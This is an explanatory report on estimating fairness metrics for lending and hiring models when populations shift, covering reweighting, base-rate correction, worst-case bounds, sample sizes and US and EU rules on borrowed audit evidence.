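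Later studies found that reducing bias on one attribute can increase it on another. One reason, according to *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), is that balancing the data by sex can unbalance it by race. The harm was smaller when the two attributes were more positively correlated. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), five methods increased bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%, while two increased it much more. A good result for one attribute is therefore at most weak evidence of a good result for another, so an auditor has to measure each separately.

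### The case for common metrics

A metric or tolerance can be wrong for a new population, but if each place chooses its own, organisations may choose those that let them pass. If our bank, which passes on equalized odds but not on statistical or predictive parity, could pick a metric separately for each region, it might never fail an audit.

Local tolerances can also be manipulated. Jafta and colleagues' method requires someone to declare how much geographic clustering is legitimate before anyone can set a threshold. An auditor who knew the true values would detect 46.6% of unfair systems with the setting they chose, but 14.6% with one that allows finer geographic patterns. A company that chose the setting after seeing the results could hide most of the unfairness. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to specify the setting in a time-stamped plan before anyone examines the outcomes, and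 want auditors to also report the verdicts under slightly coarser and finer settings.

Shared metrics also let regulators compare lenders and let researchers combine results from many places. But this is a better reason to report the same rates everywhere than to apply the same threshold. Applying a single threshold to City A and City B failed the fair system and passed the unfair one.

Local choice also doesn't necessarily give a say to the people a system affects. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged classes and castes, and the paper cites other research that found limited political will to collect and share data by caste or religion. A local audit designed by those engineers and officials might leave out caste, and Dalits could be better off with an outside rule that required every audit to report it.

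## Estimating a metric in a new population, and the rules on borrowed evidence

The metrics an auditor can estimate for a new population depend mostly on the data available there. Selection rates are the easiest, because the auditor can run the model on new applicants' records and count the approvals, even before the bank makes any decisions. With 500 applicants from each group and rates near 0.50 and 0.32, the measured gap is accurate to within about six percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about how the population has changed, so an auditor who has such records has little reason to borrow a selection rate from elsewhere.

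Most other metrics depend on outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Until then, the auditor has to combine outcomes from the old population with features from the new one, and make an assumption about what is the same in both.

### Correcting for new base rates

Suppose group 1's base rate has changed, but its repayers and defaulters look the same as before. TPR and FPR then carry over, and the auditor can solve the selection-rate formula for the new base rate:

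p = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example of base-rate shift, the bank approved 26% of group 1 in the new population. The formula correctly gives a base rate of (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10, and the auditor can then calculate the new PPV of 0.31 without any outcome data from the new population.

Asiaee and Aryan build on this idea in a procedure called TAP-GPPS, for organisations that want equal selection rates after a base-rate shift. The organisation:

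1. trains a model on source data and calibrates it within each group;
2. estimates each group's new base rate from target records that contain features and group membership but no outcomes;
3. corrects the scores for the new base rates;
4. takes a range of possible selection rates and finds, for each one, the cut-off in each group that produces it;
5. picks the selection rate with the fewest expected errors, as long as the gap between groups is within the tolerance.

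For step 2, the organisation can use the formula above or a method that works from the scores. The second method takes the old base rate as its first estimate, corrects the scores to match that estimate, uses the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeats. For group 1, the estimates are 0.50, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.20, and they eventually settle at 0.10.

Step 3 applies the odds rule described earlier, so a score of 0.9 in group 1 becomes 0.5.

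Asiaee and Aryan tested the procedure on invented data and on the 1994 census extract, with these results:

| Data and target base rates | Selection gap without TAP-GPPS | With it | Accuracy without | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 50% and 30% | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.827 | 0.810 |
| Census, 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| Census, 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |

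The separate cut-offs account for nearly all of the reduction in the gaps. On the invented data, setting separate cut-offs on uncorrected scores reduced the gap to 0.023 with the same accuracy. The correction adds little because it never changes the order of people within a group. At any given selection rate, both approaches select the same people, so the correction can affect only which rate the organisation chooses. Equalising selection rates also increased the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps from 0.029 to 0.152, and the PPV gap from 0.144 to 0.229.

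The base-rate estimates are more useful for calculating PPV and accuracy, but that takes more data. Asiaee and Aryan found that about 500 target records per group were enough to bring the selection gap below 0.05. With 500 records, the formula's estimates for group 1 would range from about 4% to 16% for the base rate and from 0.14 to 0.43 for PPV.

The researchers created the shifts themselves, as in their test of equalized odds, so the assumption was bound to hold. They describe further tests on COMPAS and medical-spending data but report no results from them.

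### Reweighting for covariate shift

Covariate shift changes only how common each kind of person is, so the auditor can keep the old cases and give each one a weight:

weight = share of such people in the target / share of such people in the source

Suppose the source data contain four people from one group, two with higher incomes and two with lower incomes. In the target population, a quarter of the group has a higher income.

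| Person | Income | Decision | Would repay? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | higher | approved | yes | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 |
| Ben | higher | approved | yes | 0.5 |
| Carla | lower | refused | yes | 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 |
| Dev | lower | refused | no | 1.5 |

The bank approved two of the three repayers, a TPR of 0.67. In the weighted data, the three repayers count as 2.5 people and the two approved repayers as 1, so the estimated TPR in the target population is 0.40. Weighted evaluations that compare groups within one population use similar arithmetic.

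With many features, hardly any two people are exactly alike, so analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts which population each record came from, as in the tests on the skin data. This works badly when the populations barely overlap. If only 10 of 1,000 source applicants resemble half of the target population, those 10 people determine half the result. If a kind of person is missing from the source, no weighting can correct for that. Reweighting also requires source outcomes for refused applicants, which a bank normally doesn't have.

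The choice of assumption can matter more than any of these details. The next table shows the results of both methods for group 1 under the three changes from the earlier example. Each cell gives the base rate, TPR and PPV, in that order.

| What really changed | True values | Estimate assuming base-rate shift | Estimate assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10, 0.80, 0.31 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.77 |
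| Mix of features | 0.31, 0.48, 0.75 | 0, 0.80, 0 | 0.31, 0.48, 0.75 |
| Chance of repaying, given features | 0.45, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 |

Each method is exactly right when its own assumption holds, but badly wrong when the other method's assumption holds instead. Any auditor would question an estimated base rate of zero, but a covariate shift half as large would produce a believable estimate of 25% when the true rate was 41%. Neither method detects the concept shift, because it leaves the features unchanged.

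Target records without outcomes can't show which assumption is right. They can sometimes rule out base-rate shift, which requires the new applicants to look like some mixture of the old repayers and old defaulters, but they can never rule out covariate shift, because it allows any mix of features.

### When causal knowledge helps

Singh and colleagues try to replace guesswork about the type of shift with a causal graph showing which variables differ between the two populations and what those variables affect. An engineer then looks for a set of features that meets two conditions:

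- People with the same values of these features have the same chance of the outcome in both populations.
- The features have the same distribution in both populations among the people the fairness metric compares. For statistical parity, that means everyone in a given group, and for equalized odds, everyone in a given group with a given outcome.

If both hold, the engineer can measure the fairness gap on source data and reweight only the overall error. The engineer can then find the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness constraint in the target without target outcomes. With no target data at all, the engineer can still train on the chosen features. Singh and colleagues prove that, for statistical parity, equal TPR or equal FPR, the resulting model has the smallest worst-case error of any fair model across all populations that meet the conditions.

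If group membership is one of the chosen features, the conditions imply, except in unusual cases, that within each group the chosen features and the outcome have the same distribution in both populations. Only group sizes and the features the engineer left out can differ. In practice, the method therefore mostly means finding and leaving out unstable features, such as temperature in the flu example.

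Singh and colleagues tested the method by predicting acute kidney injury from the intensive-care records of about 24,000 patients. They reduced the share of women in the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted a blood test from half of the target records, to imitate a hospital that orders the test less often. They left the blood test out of the model. Adding a fairness constraint reduced the largest violation of equalized odds in the target by 47%, while a measure of predictive performance fell by only 0.8%. But both changes to the data were artificial and of kinds the method can handle, unlike a change in something that directly causes the outcome, such as a new source of kidney damage.

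The method has the advantage of returning no model when no set of features qualifies. However, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that most of the conditions cannot be tested without outcomes from the target population, so the result is only as reliable as the graph.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor with no target data might still be willing to assume that the two populations differ by no more than a certain amount. Chen and colleagues calculate how large a fairness gap could then become. For two groups under covariate shift, their bound on the gap in selection rates is

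target gap ≤ source gap + √[s₁ × (1 − s₁) × v₁] + √[s₂ × (1 − s₂) × v₂]

where s is a group's selection rate in the source and v is the variance of its members' weights, calculated as in the four-person example. If a group's mix of features doesn't change, every weight is 1 and v is 0.

For the covariate shift in our bank's group 1, v is 0.38, so the bound is 0.18 + √(0.25 × 0.38) = 0.49. The true gap is 0.12. The bound allows group 1's selection rate to move by up to 0.31, close to the actual 0.30, but it is calculated for the worst case, in which the move widens the gap. Group 1 had the higher rate and its rate fell, so the original gap closed and a smaller one opened in the other direction.

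The bound for base-rate shift is simpler. It is the original gap plus, for each group, the largest possible change in the base rate multiplied by TPR − FPR. If neither of the bank's base rates moves by more than 10 points, the gap can't exceed 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.30.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on models trained on about 1.6 million American census records. When a model trained on a state's 2014 data was applied to its 2018 data, the base-rate bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. When a model was moved between states, the covariate bound on selection rates was useful only at some cut-offs. Neither bound's assumption held exactly, so the bounds were not strict guarantees in these tests.

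For selection rates, the covariate bound is also least useful when there is enough target data to work out the weights, because anyone with that data could run the model on the same records and measure the gap directly. The bound is more useful before any data exist, when a company is deciding whether a planned launch is too risky, but then the limit on v has to come from judgement or experience of similar moves.

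### How many local outcomes are enough?

The most reliable approach is to collect outcomes in the target population, but this can be expensive for a rare outcome. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75, using a standard test at the 5% level. The usual formula gives

2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The auditor needs this many people with the positive outcome in each group. The total number of people whose outcomes the auditor must learn depends on the base rate.

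| Base rate | People with known outcomes needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,200 |
| 20% | 5,500 |
| 5% | 22,000 |
| 1% | 110,000 |

With only 500 people from a group whose base rate is 5%, the auditor would have about 25 positive cases, and the estimated TPR could easily be off by 16 points. In the veterans' hospitals, where fewer than 40 women per quarter died within 30 days of surgery, collecting 1,100 deaths would take almost seven years.

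The auditor needs a smaller sample if one group is so large that its TPR is already well known. About 590 positive cases from the other group are then enough, or roughly 12,000 people at a base rate of 5%. Detecting a 10-point gap instead requires about 290 positive cases per group. To estimate TPR, a lender must also learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, which it can do only by lending to some of them, ideally a random sample. Estimating PPV doesn't require lending to refused applicants. For any metric, failing to find a gap in a sample too small to detect one is not evidence that the gap is small.

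### When the law accepts evidence from elsewhere

New York City explicitly allows borrowed data in the bias audits it requires for automated hiring tools. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an audit should normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' use of the tool. As Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains, an employer may rely on other employers' historical data only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor generated and obtained the test data, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

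These conditions do little to ensure that the result applies to the employer relying on it. Suppose other employers' data cover 9,900 men and 9,900 women, with selection rates of 50% and 43%. A small employer adds data on 100 men, of whom it selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected 20. Its own impact ratio is 0.40, but adding its data lowers the pooled ratio only from 0.860 to 0.855. An employer that has never used the tool contributes no data, so its first audit provides no direct evidence about its own applicants. The impact ratio is a particularly poor metric to borrow because it can change with either the base rates or the mix of applicants.

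The federal employment guidelines set stricter conditions on similarity. Section 7 of the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* covers validity studies, which test whether a hiring procedure predicts performance on the job. An employer may borrow another organisation's study if the study clearly shows that the procedure is valid, if people in both jobs do substantially the same main work, and if the study examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant part of the employer's own labour market. An employer that can't feasibly run its own fairness study may temporarily rely on one that lacks this fairness evidence. Employers may not borrow a study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly.

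The Guidelines also allow borrowed evidence about selection rates in one situation, when an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but cover too few people to be reliable. An agency may then consider the effect of the same procedure, used in the same way, in similar circumstances elsewhere. This use of outside data is sensible because it supplements a weak local measurement instead of replacing it.

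By December 2026, the Guidelines' legal position was precarious. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the Labor Department's copy, which applied to federal contractors, from October 26. The EEOC's version was due to remain in place until its planned rescission took effect in January 2027. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House renewed its approval of the associated record-keeping requirements until June 2029. The requirements would still end if the EEOC repealed them.

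Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to build and test high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Training, validation and testing data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. A provider can combine datasets to meet the representativeness requirement, so it may use foreign data, but it would struggle to defend data that left out an important local group.

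Article 10 doesn't name a fairness metric, set a tolerance or require a fresh audit in every country. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring and credit systems until December 2027 at the latest. A provider's current obligations under Article 10 depend on the outcome of that proposal.
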